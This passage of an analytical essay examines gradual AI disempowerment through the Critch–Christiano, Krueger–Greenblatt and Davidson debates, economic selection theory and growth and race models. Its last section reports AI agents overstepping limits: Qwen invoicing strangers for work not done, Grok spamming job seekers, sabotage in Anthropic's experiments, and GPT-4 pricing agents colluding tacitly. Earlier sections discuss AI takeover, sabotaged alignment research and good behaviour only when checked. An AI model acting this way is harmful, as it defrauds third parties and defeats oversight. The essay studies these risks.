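Shulman's version of the objection rests on how concentrated power already is. When he wrote in 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total he put at over $130 trillion. The world total seems to be adjusted for price differences between countries while the other figures are not, so these countries' real share was larger. Their governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much lesser reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers warned them that they were going to die, a handful of actors could force everyone to slow down. Shulman concludes that AI that tries to help its owners, and doesn't lie to them or murder them, would remove most of the risk. He allows that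 the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that the situation could change if tiny firms and countries matched the great powers before anyone could stop them.

Duvenaud answers that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to avoid it. They may see that a world war is coming, and their efforts to prevent it can make it more likely. Companies grow more bureaucratic even though everyone involved has seen it happen many times. Makers of clickbait know that it wastes people's time, and giving each of them an aligned AI wouldn't change what the market rewards. Even a civilisation that did coordinate would have to keep spending resources on coordination. Wiblin, summarising the interview, compares this to the way a body spends resources on fighting cancer.

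Kosoy suggested that aligned AI could handle this problem too, since owners could ask their systems to design better ways to cooperate. Davidson describes an obstacle, which is that one country's AI can't rely on a treaty unless it can inspect the other country's AI, including all its code and training data. The other country refuses because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets, and nobody has verified that AI either.

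Another of Kulveit's co-authors, David Krueger, argues that asking for advice takes too long. He uses a simple model of two competing teams to illustrate that, once software can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits for its humans to think will lose to one that doesn't. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that he wasn't suggesting humans should make the decisions. They could let AI run everything and still ask it now and then whether they were about to lose control.

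Krueger also doubts that aligned AI would prevent reckless choices. An aligned AI might tell its owner that it can build a successor which will beat the competition but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and ask whether to proceed. An owner who expects to go out of business otherwise might say yes. The result may well be a misaligned AI, but an aligned AI would have built it with its owner's informed consent.

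Shulman thinks stopping AI from killing everybody would be more like avoiding nuclear war than limiting climate change, because leaders would be acting to prevent their own imminent deaths. The nuclear comparison fits the end of a gradual decline better than the beginning. Early on, the danger is decades away and each government can hope that the others will make the sacrifices, much as with climate change. Later the danger is obvious, but by then a government may depend on the systems it needs to switch off.

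Davidson, by contrast, thinks the slow pace means most of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them with it. Waiting works only if people understand the problem while they can still act on it, and neither side has much evidence about whether they will.

### Whether they would want to keep control

Greenblatt thinks that selfishness alone, without coordination, should leave some humans in control. He argues that shareholders, directors and politicians each want to keep their own power, so they will vote against arrangements that give it to machines. Nobody who runs an organisation would align its AI with a mission statement instead of with the people now in charge, he argues, because that would be crazily disempowering. He still finds it plausible that more than half of humanity could die in conflicts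 during the transition. He also admits that, in principle, people grabbing for power could harm one another so much that all of them end up with almost none, but he doesn't see a plausible case in which this happens.

Kulveit thinks this exaggerates how much leaders direct their institutions. In Kulveit's view, prime ministers and chief executives mostly do what their institutions require, receive money and status in return, and sincerely believe in what they are doing. That seems a fair description of many leaders. But institutions constrain leaders largely through other people, such as directors who can dismiss them and voters who can vote them out, so other people hold the power that a prime minister lacks. In a state that runs without people, AI systems would have to keep leaders acting in the institution's interests, and the leaders would have to have allowed this.

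In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch describes successionism, his term for accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He expects a similar share of humanity to tolerate an economy that no longer serves people, and to gain power by doing so, until they too are dead. Their AI systems could obey them perfectly throughout, so this scenario does not require misaligned AI.

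This is a counterexample to the objection, because every AI does what its principal wants and everyone still loses control. But the evidence for it is weak. What people say to a colleague about the fate of the species is a poor guide to what they would do when their own children's lives are at stake, and AI developers may not end up running states and companies. Although no AI in the example needs a takeover goal, the catastrophe still has something like a set of culprits, namely the humans who are willing to let AI take over.

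Leaders might also hand over control gladly and be right to do so. Davidson thinks aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than people, and that refusing to let it decide might be a grave mistake. If the AI then looked after what people care about, humanity would have kept control as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines it. Critics who treat every such handover as a loss assume the AI will fail people afterwards, and they need to explain how it would do so.

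### Three failings with one name

Much of the disagreement comes from calling very different failings "misalignment". At least three of them matter here:

- **A takeover goal.** The DAOs that threaten heads of state in the production web have one.
- **Behaving well only when checked.** The AI does good work where someone is likely to look, and worse work elsewhere.
- **Failing to inform or represent people.** The AI does its task but doesn't mention that the results are harming anyone, or it serves a crude or outdated version of what people want.

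These scenarios require very different things of an AI. A takeover goal has to last until the AI has a chance to act on it. Behaving well only when checked doesn't require a plan, though it can look like scheming. Training rewards the results that people measure, so a system may learn to produce those. Davidson describes an AI of this kind that takes its reward and doesn't try to cover its tracks or stop people from improving their oversight. Failing to inform people requires no aim at all. For example, a purchasing program may give no information about the river because nobody built it to.

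Christiano's darkest example is an AI that does good things only when people can check, knowing that its other actions will kill them. Such an AI is much closer to having a takeover goal than to being merely careless. Readers who have this example in mind, rather than the silent purchasing program, will find it obvious that Critch's story needs badly misaligned AI.

| Scenario | What has to be wrong with the AI |
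|---|---|
| Flash war | A malfunction or bad judgement is enough |
| Production web, slow versions | It behaves well only when checked, or fails to inform and represent its owners; a takeover goal only if it resists people or appeases them to prevent interference |
| Production web with drones | It has a takeover goal |
| Gradual disempowerment of most people | Nothing; obedient AI makes this easier |
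| Gradual disempowerment of everyone, with leaders unaware | It fails to inform or represent them |
| Gradual disempowerment of everyone, with leaders aware | Nothing, if the leaders cannot agree on a response or do not want one |

The objectors are right that the easiest ways for everybody to lose control involve some failing in the AI, but it is often one that we wouldn't notice in an ordinary product. Whether it counts as misalignment depends on why the AI keeps quiet. If it simply fails to tell its owner something the owner would want to know, it lacks intent alignment. If a company or a government told it to keep quiet, it is aligned with them and not with the person using it. A co-author of the paper, apparently Krueger, told Davidson that misalignment is an extremely weak condition to rely on, because today's systems aren't aligned either.

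Another commenter on Davidson's essay observed that if people remained economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. On this view, the economic part of the argument matters even if every version of the scenario requires misaligned AI, because it explains why moderate misalignment could be fatal once people are no longer indispensable.

### Whether half-aligned AI would stay that way

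According to Davidson, gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned and stays that way for years, which he doubts would happen. People could put millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans, to work on alignment. If the systems were aligned enough to make progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would make faster progress, until they had solved the problem. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work and pretend to be aligned, the danger would again come from AI that seeks power. Davidson allows for AI that cares only about its local reward and neither helps nor obstructs the research, but he expects that people would probably notice and keep trying.

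Trial and error works best for failings that people can measure. If an AI system inflates expense claims, researchers can count the false claims, try several remedies and keep the one that works. If a gradual drift takes thirty years to hurt anyone, they have nothing to count until late. One reader, trying to describe the paper's point of view, imagined AI that is perfectly aligned as far as anyone can tell but has faults that appear only over longer periods. The same reader suggested that commercial incentives might produce AI that is superhuman at most work but poor at research into such problems. Another replied that even gradual progress might need only a few months or years.

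People also have to want the remedy and use it. The co-author who replied to Davidson expects large trade-offs between safety and performance, and therefore expects competition to keep misaligned AI in use even after researchers learn how to align it. Similarly, Davidson's own best argument for the scenario involves a shrinking share of the economy working on the problem.

Some researchers think we have almost left the middle level already. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough to keep AI under human control. In January 2026, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment makes no further progress. These are two people's judgements, and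 the article concludes that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Both judgements also concern extinction and control, and an AI that is quite safe in those respects could still tell its users what they want to hear.

Davidson's argument is therefore convincing when AI fails in ways its owners dislike and can detect, but much weaker when the owners don't mind the failures or make money from them. The middle level could then last for decades, even with no technical obstacle to ending it, because nobody would pay to end it.

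### How likely the participants think it is

The available figures are personal opinions, and some are old. In 2021 Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom this century at 10 per cent or more, meaning that two or more cultures would keep giving up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3 per cent at most. Both figures were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss the dangers and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

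By 2024 he had become much gloomier. He gave a 35 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability and die out as a result. He gave another 50 per cent chance that humanity would die out later by gradually ceding control, most likely between 2030 and 2040. The categories don't quite match those of 2021, but in both years he considered the slow route more likely than the sudden one.

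In 2025, Davidson guessed that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment was "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He had spent a couple of days on the paper and called his notes very rough. His guess is compatible with Critch's, despite seeming to point the other way, because Critch's race to the bottom doesn't assume that anyone has solved alignment, and Davidson would count many of the same futures under misalignment. The co-author who replied to Davidson also complained that the comparison sets the bar too high, since a danger can be worth attention even if others are more likely.

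In Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud gave a 70 to 80 per cent chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100. But he thinks the most likely future combines the two accounts, with people gradually losing part of their influence before either alignment fails or something takes over much faster.

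## Whether competition can take the place of a goal

Critch's, Krueger's and Duvenaud's arguments all depend on competition pushing the world in one direction for decades, whether or not any AI system intends the result. Economists have long argued about a similar idea. Their textbooks assume that companies maximise profit, but real managers rarely know enough to do that, and some don't try. One defence is that this hardly matters, because the companies that survive are those that happen to act profitably.

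### Survival without intention

The economist Armen Alchian gave an influential version of this defence in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road it is can predict that all the traffic will soon be there, even though the travellers know nothing about the petrol. If someone moved the petrol to another road, some of the stranded travellers could set off again, and the traffic would shift without any driver having changed route.

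Companies need profits as drivers need petrol. Whether a company can carry on depends on whether it makes money, whatever its managers were thinking. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone is loafing. Alchian thinks luck could explain even very long success. In an example he takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. We therefore can't infer that a hundred-year-old company is well run unless we know how many companies started out with it.

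Alchian's remarks on wages are the most relevant to automation. Suppose wages rise, and every manager truthfully tells a researcher that the company has kept the same number of workers. Companies that already used more machinery and fewer workers still now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive and the average company becomes more automated. Alchian concludes that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary". By the same reasoning, AI could replace people throughout an economy even if no company decided to replace anyone.

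Alchian believes that managers copy competitors who seem to be doing well, rather than acting at random, and that they sometimes copy badly and stumble on something better. He compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. He does not expect the result to be ideal, since the market can select only from what somebody has tried. The economist Milton Friedman made a bolder claim in 1953. As *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) explains, Friedman thought economists could treat companies as if they maximised profit even when managers acted from habit or by chance, because companies that failed to maximise profit would lose resources.

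### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how well a market could work if its traders had no strategy. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Twelve traders were either buyers or sellers of an unnamed good. The experimenters told each buyer what a unit was worth to them and each seller what a unit would cost. Anyone could call out a price at any time, and a trade took place as soon as a bid met an offer. In some markets the traders were business students. In others they were programs that drew whole-number prices at random between 1 and 200 and did not learn. One kind of program could name any price in that range, while the other could not name a price at which it would lose money.

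Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the gain traders made as a share of the gain they could have made. If a buyer values a unit at 120 and it costs the seller 70, their trade creates a gain of 50 whatever price they agree on. Across five patterns of supply and demand, the students and the programs that avoided losses both achieved close to 99 per cent efficiency, while the programs with no restriction achieved about 90 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency came mainly from the rules of the market rather than the traders' intelligence or motives. If that were true of economies in general, many erratic AI systems could run one about as well as clever planners.

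But markets also set prices, and the random traders did much worse at that. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* (1997) that random traders' average price can be far from the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand, when supply and demand are asymmetric. The size of the gap can be predicted from probabilities alone. Individual prices also varied more. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat found a typical standard deviation of 8.5 among random traders, compared with 1.7 among people. A simple program that learned which bids other traders accepted matched the human figure almost exactly.

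Gjerstad and Shachat also object that Gode and Sunder call the rule against losses a budget constraint and treat it as part of the market. A buyer with 200 in her purse can pay 200 for something she values at 120, and no market organiser could stop her without knowing what it was worth to her. The rule therefore describes the traders, who refuse every deal that would make them worse off. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly concludes that these traders are more rational than people had believed, because they improve their position without maximising anything.

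To refuse a loss, a program only has to compare two numbers, which hardly amounts to a local objective. But it has to do so in every trade, so these programs always refuse losses even though they act randomly in nearly every other respect. They also get many chances to draw a new price. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, when programs don't get these new draws, refusing losses is no longer enough for efficiency, and learning helps a great deal. Ladley reports that efficiency falls when traders take part in several linked markets, and steel, electricity and construction would be linked in this way in the production web.

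Even where random traders make a market efficient, they may not last in it. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to search for strategies that beat random ones, and found some. Sunder himself later took a more qualified view than the original conclusion, writing in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that some market outcomes are robust to the intelligence of the traders while others are sensitive to it.

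The experimenters also decided what the good was worth to each buyer, which matters for the AI scenarios. The market satisfied those values efficiently but did not create them. It would have supplied bread if the values had represented people who wanted bread, or factories if they had represented companies that wanted more factories. The experiment shows that a market can do without shrewd traders, but it doesn't show that an economy can move away from what people want without somebody, or something, bidding for other things.

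### What has to persist

Alchian's travellers choose a road once and stay on it. Suppose they chose a new road at random every morning instead. Each day some drivers would take the petrol road, but taking it on Monday would not make a driver any more likely to choose it on Tuesday. Nearly everyone would eventually run out of petrol, and the traffic would never settle on the petrol road.

Sidney Winter addressed this problem in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Selection works only if companies keep their ways of making decisions long enough for profits to make the better ones more common. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, treats Winter's work as a critique of Friedman, who had included pure chance among the possible causes of business behaviour. The critique applies equally to the simplest reading of Alchian. If a company grows because it happened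 to do the profitable thing, but still chooses at random afterwards, its growth does not make profitable choices more likely.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that companies use one of two pricing rules, and that those with the better rule grow 10 per cent more each year than the others. Every year a fraction m of companies abandon their rule and choose between the two by tossing a coin. If x is the share of business that uses the better rule, it settles where

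x = (1 − m) × 1.1x / (1 + 0.1x) + m/2

| Companies that toss a coin each year | Business that eventually uses the better rule |
|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent |
| 1 per cent | About 95 per cent |
| 10 per cent | About 68 per cent |
| 50 per cent | About 52 per cent |
| All | 50 per cent |

The better rule is equally profitable in every row, but when half the companies change at random each year, competition has almost no effect on which rule they use.

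Competition can favour a disposition only if it persists, but the disposition need not be a goal. A bakery that always charges 30 per cent more than its costs has a rule that competition can favour, even if nobody remembers why the owner chose 30. Winter later developed this view with Richard Nelson in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, which describes companies as having certain capabilities and decision rules at any given time while searching for better ones.

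In an automated company, the disposition could be in the software or in a budget or contract that outlasts the software. It can be hard to see in individual decisions. Suppose one company's software replaces a departing employee with a program 60 per cent of the time, and a rival's does so 50 per cent of the time, each apparently at random. After a thousand departures, the first company will have replaced about 600 people and the second about 500, and chance will rarely shift either number by more than about 30. If replacing people is profitable, the first company will grow faster. But if the two rates changed unpredictably with every software update, the advantage would not accumulate.

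Competition can therefore take the place of a goal in explaining why an economy keeps automating. It explains less about how a company with no staff manages its affairs, which required a standing objective in the production web. Competition may also favour AI systems with goals. If companies with good long-term plans outgrow the others, they will buy or copy the software that plans best, and that software is likely to have a standing objective. Such systems would then become more common, even though the economy itself had no goal.

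### Selection among real companies

Companies are founded, grow and fail slowly, so the ones we see at any moment may not be the ones that competition would eventually favour. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reviews several reasons for this. In one set of models, competing organisations took a very long time to reach a stable state, and a weaker strategy often survived if it gained a foothold early. Institutional protection can keep large organisations alive even when they compete badly. And if luck tends to persist and is sometimes extreme, the top performers may be the lucky companies, so that selection works against the most skilled.

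The same review describes a study which found that companies that move quickly into promising new areas tend to do worse there because they lack a history of commitment to the relevant knowledge. This supports Winter's point that consistency matters, and it suggests that the automated company quickest to enter new areas would not necessarily win.

AI could make selection faster, because companies can copy software exactly and almost instantly. Successful routines could then spread without anyone going bankrupt. But if every company licenses the same software, competition has fewer differences to select from. Today's evidence that selection is slow and noisy is a reason to doubt that the production web would develop as smoothly as Critch describes, but not to think that competition among automated companies would be weak.

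### How fast generous owners lose ground

Even strong competition need not work against human control. Christiano argued, in reply to Critch, that a company run for its shareholders can produce about as efficiently as one run only to grow. The two differ when the first pays money out, because the second can reinvest it. Critch agreed that production would be the same up to that point, but thought humans could not exist at the limit of this process, where companies reinvest everything.

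Christiano estimated how quickly we would approach that limit. He thought that if the average owner saves 99 per cent and you save 95 per cent, your share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. He didn't show his calculation, and the result depends on what people are saving and how often they spend the rest.

Suppose first that these are shares of income, and that everyone's wealth grows at a rate proportional to their saving rate. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, your wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so your share of total wealth falls to about 69% of what it was.

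If the saving rates are instead shares of wealth, and everyone spends the unsaved part once each time the economy doubles, then growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings and your share falls to (0.95/0.99)^13.3, or about 0.58, of its starting value. Falling to half would take about 17 doublings. Christiano's estimate is therefore a little high in both cases, so his argument is slightly stronger than he made it sound.

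Both calculations assume that all owners earn the same return, and they leave out taxes, theft and war. Christiano noted that taxes usually transfer much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. He allowed that countries with low taxes might gradually win out, but more slowly than countries typically lose property in wars.

The result changes when owners want more than a small luxury. On the first set of assumptions, someone who saves only half their income ends up about 100 times richer, but with about 1 per cent of their original share. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Whether it leads to absolute disempowerment depends on whether the other owners respect that person's property.

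On the second set of assumptions, the faster the economy grows, the less time the thriftiest have to overtake everyone else. If the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take about 312 years to grow 10,000-fold. Over that time, someone who spent 5 per cent of their wealth every year, while others spent 1 per cent, would end up with less than three millionths of their original share. If the economy doubled every year, the same growth would take just over 13 years, and they would keep more than half of their share.

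### The cost of keeping people alive

In his discussion with Krueger, Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone costs around 1 per cent of world GDP, and that the percentage would fall as AI grew the economy. Another participant replied that food is a very low standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would cost closer to 100 per cent of today's GDP.

The same participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. The first employs one person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the other $5,000, while the second employs ten AI workers. Investors prefer the second company, which cuts its prices and drives the first into bankruptcy. Greenblatt didn't dispute that people might lose their jobs, but was arguing that some people could stay alive and in control, and could cheaply keep everyone else alive too. Those people would need to own the second company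 but wouldn't need to work there.

The other participant then asked whether the argument would apply to countries. Could a country that supports its citizens survive against one that spends everything on power? A simple growth model suggests that it could, depending on when the spending on citizens starts and whether it keeps rising. The model assumes that each country's output is proportional to its capital, that the two start out equal, and that one reinvests all its output while the other supports its citizens first and reinvests the rest.

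If the second country spends a fixed amount equal to 1 per cent of its initial output, it ends up only about 1 per cent smaller than its rival, however long the two keep growing, because the early loss compounds at the same rate as everything else the country owns. If it always spends 1 per cent of its current output, it keeps falling further behind, but slowly. By the time its rival has grown 10,000-fold, the second country is about 9 per cent smaller.

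In this model, a country that maintained today's whole standard of living from the first day would have nothing left to reinvest and would never grow. A country whose economy had already grown tenfold could maintain the same standard with 10 per cent of its output, which would make it about 10 per cent smaller in the long run. The dangerous period is therefore the beginning, before growth has reduced the share of output needed to support people. Critch likewise thinks that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but that companies and countries that disregard human values could gain an important advantage early on.

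A 1 per cent handicap could still be fatal in a war between evenly matched countries. But if an enormous economy let its people starve, competition would be a poor explanation, because feeding them would cost almost nothing. More likely, whoever controlled the economy didn't want to feed them, or nobody could give the order.

### Two teams in a race

Krueger's model makes competition much harsher. Teams A and B each consist of humans and AI, with the humans initially in charge. Each team decides whether to keep its humans in charge for the next week, and only the team with more power at the end of it survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, but only if its humans are certain to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that Team A will survive and that its humans will no longer be in charge.

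If the teams are otherwise equal, A can't do worse than B, because every plan available to B's AI is also available to A's. We can't infer from this how much better A will do. The condition might reduce B's power by half or by one part in a thousand. Under Krueger's rule that only one team survives, the size of the reduction doesn't matter, because B disappears either way.

Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, and suggested that B should ask its AI to make the humans as powerful as possible. The AI could then seek power exactly as A's does, while letting the humans decide what to do with the resources in the long run. If alignment were solved, B would give up almost nothing beyond what it takes to keep its humans alive.

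Greenblatt also replaced the identical teams with two AI companies. Company B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind the other to three months ahead. If alignment is solved and only one company can win, B wins almost half the time.

If alignment isn't solved, B pauses for a month to work on it and has a 50 per cent chance of success. It can now win only if it began more than one month ahead. Leads of between one and three months cover two of the six months in the range, so

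P(B's humans keep control) = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

The pause reduces B's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/3, and the possibility that the alignment work fails reduces its chance of winning with an aligned AI to 1/6, a third of the original chance. A wins in four cases out of six, and in one B wins but has failed to align its AI. The pause may still be worth it. Without it, B would win half the time, so pausing gives B's humans a better chance whenever an AI built without the pause would have less than a one in three chance of being aligned.

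How much the pause hurts B's chances also depends on how close the race is. If leads could be as long as a year in either direction, B would still win 11 times out of 24 after pausing for a month. Its humans would then keep control about 23 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent.

Greenblatt doesn't think B's failure in this example is gradual disempowerment. B's humans lose because they couldn't align their AI and because the people at A didn't care about keeping control. If the people at A had cared, the two companies could in principle have agreed to slow down.

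Writers also disagree about whether rivalry between states has a single winner. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to take over the world. Others think countermeasures would defeat any attempt, or that spies would soon erase the lead. A government that believes the first view may cut back on safety even if the second is correct. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China could lead to humanity losing control of AI, although they think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The pressure in that case comes largely from what governments believe about each other, so unlike the pressure on a company that is running out of money, it could weaken if those beliefs changed.

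### Paying for safety once or forever

Greenblatt suggested that his disagreement with Krueger depends on whether safety involves a one-time loss or a perpetual one. In his example, B takes the loss once, by spending an extra month on work that may produce AI systems that try to keep humans in power and to align their own successors. These systems might fail, but Greenblatt counts that risk as part of the one-time loss.

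Krueger expects people to keep trading safety for performance. Even if somebody built a perfectly aligned AI, it would be irresponsible to trust it without strong evidence, which Krueger expects to be extremely expensive. People who released the system without that evidence because it seemed aligned would get ahead, and the same temptation would arise with each new model.

In an invented example, one company loses 20 per cent of its relative size once and keeps the other 80 per cent indefinitely. Another loses 2 per cent of its relative size each time the economy doubles. The second company is better off at first, but falls below 80 per cent after about 11 doublings. It takes about 34 doublings to fall to half, by which time the economy has grown about 17 billion-fold. If it lost 20 per cent per doubling instead, it would fall to half after about three doublings. A recurring loss is therefore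 dangerous on a timescale that matters to us only if it is fairly large, or if a small disadvantage is enough to eliminate a company.

Greenblatt accepts that values could drift if checking that successors share them were a large, lasting burden and people refused to take it on. But an AI with goals of its own would also want its successors to share them, so it would have to check too. Only rivals that didn't care what their successors wanted, as long as they kept growing, could avoid the burden entirely.

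### Critch's ruthless subculture

Critch was thinking of roughly this kind of rival. He told Christiano that organisations with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to outcompete those that value something else, such as good relationships between parents and children. To explain how, he imagined two cultures, A and B, that both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture called A′ begins to favour efficient business over those values. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. A′ comes to dominate public discussion in A and builds fully automated companies, which make A more productive than B. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders are too weak to suppress A′, and B lets a similar subculture develop to keep up.

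Like the successionists Critch described later, the members of A′ have obedient AI and eventually lose control themselves. Critch argues that each advantage can be too small to provoke regulation, yet the advantages can still add up over time.

Christiano asked why A′ would win. People who care about human flourishing can also invest their money now to have more influence later, so why would people who want power for its own sake do any better? Critch replied that the easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to invest in A′ or copy it. There would then be more and more organisations like A′, which could cooperate easily because they shared the same simple goal. They would also have a reason to trick everyone else into thinking they weren't going to take over. Critch was drawing on a suggestion by the writer Wei Dai that groups with uniform values may outcompete groups with mixed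 values because they coordinate better.

Christiano thought this explained why A′ would keep its lead, but not how it got ahead. He also doubted that companies that all wanted to maximise production would help one another. If the United States and China each had a widget industry, an American company that freely shared its discoveries with Chinese companies would lose money, and competition would favour an American rival that charged for them. Charging would also benefit the United States, so competition gives the widget-makers no special reason to cooperate with each other at their countries' expense.

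Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. He said the departments best at making such deals would be fast, simple ones with little connection to human values. They could gradually take over their companies, because each deal, taken alone, would look good for the company. That is possible, but Critch didn't give the concrete example Christiano had asked for, and the two left the matter there.

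Evolutionary theory suggests another way for A′ to get ahead. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* notes that a harmful trait can "hitchhike" alongside a useful one and become more common despite its harm. If the fastest management software also happened to neglect people, companies would buy it for its speed and the neglect would spread with it, even if neglecting people made nobody any money. The neglect would last only until somebody sold equally fast software that treated people better, which depends on how hard such software is to build. In this version, nobody has to want power or trick anyone, whereas the members of A′ do both.

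## Experiments with AI agents that compete, trade and imitate

If neglect of people can spread through an economy just because it comes with fast software, researchers should be able to see something similar on a small scale. They have been giving AI agents ordinary jobs, such as setting a price or writing a program, and letting them compete, trade or read one another's work. The agents often behaved badly, though the researchers rarely asked them to. For the catastrophe scenarios, it matters whether the bad behaviour came from the task, from competition or from the example of other agents.

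### Told only to make money

The simplest tests have no rivals in them. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes what happened when seven leading models each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a public forum and spammed them. Most of the agents spent most of their time asleep, one of them for over 40 hours in a row. (Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately.)

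A local objective is enough to explain all of this. Qwen did more than give a fixed response, since it tried another way of getting money when one failed, but nothing suggests that it pursued anything beyond its balance. The best alternative explanation is that the instruction was bad because it set no limits, and a model could have taken it as permission to ignore them. But few owners who say "make as much money as possible" want to commit fraud, and an intent-aligned AI would account for that. So the result shows that following an order badly can hurt strangers, but it leaves open whether we should call the AI misaligned.

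Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, set stricter rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to offer easy refunds. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 businesses lost money, about $2,700 in total, and they made 12 sales between them. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

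If investors had copied the software with the best results after those 77 hours, they would have copied the one that did the least. The money the other models spent might have paid off over a year. Competition can only reward results that appear in the period investors look at, so it may not pick out good long-term planners quickly.

Harm can also come from ordinary tasks that conflict. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, published several experiments of this kind in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In one, quoted in skybrian's *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same server program in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first, and the researchers watched for four hours. *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's experiments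 led to sabotage as well as price-fixing.

Three human contractors with these instructions would probably have undone one another's work too, so whoever assigned the jobs is at least partly to blame. But the conflict is still evidence about the agents' goals, because copies of one model should share any hidden long-term aim and have a reason to cooperate on it. If they fight over a programming language instead, their assigned tasks affect their behavior more than anything they have in common.

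### Two firms that never speak

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two firms in a simulated market and let GPT-4 set the price for each. A run lasted 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer. Their top priority was to maximise the user's long-run profit.

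With a unit cost of 1, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units when the firms charge p₁ and p₂. The competitive price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, works out at about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
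| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| First firm cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

A firm that undercuts its rival gains about 7 in that round, but loses about 12 in every later round if the cut starts a price war that lowers both firms' prices to 1.47. Two firms that avoid undercutting for this reason can keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

The GPT-4 agents kept prices above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions that Fish and colleagues tried, with 21 runs of each. In one version, the researchers repeated that profit came first, and in the other they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopolist's. They got similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2.

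The agents wrote plans for themselves between rounds, and a few of these mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. This raised the price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both effects are real but small compared with the gap of about 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

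The agents' actual retaliation was mild too. Under the profit-focused instructions, when a competitor's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was about 0.01 lower on average. If the cut lasted, the agent's price would end up only about 0.02 lower. A competitor could have profited by undercutting such an agent, so caution seems to have done more than punishment to keep prices up.

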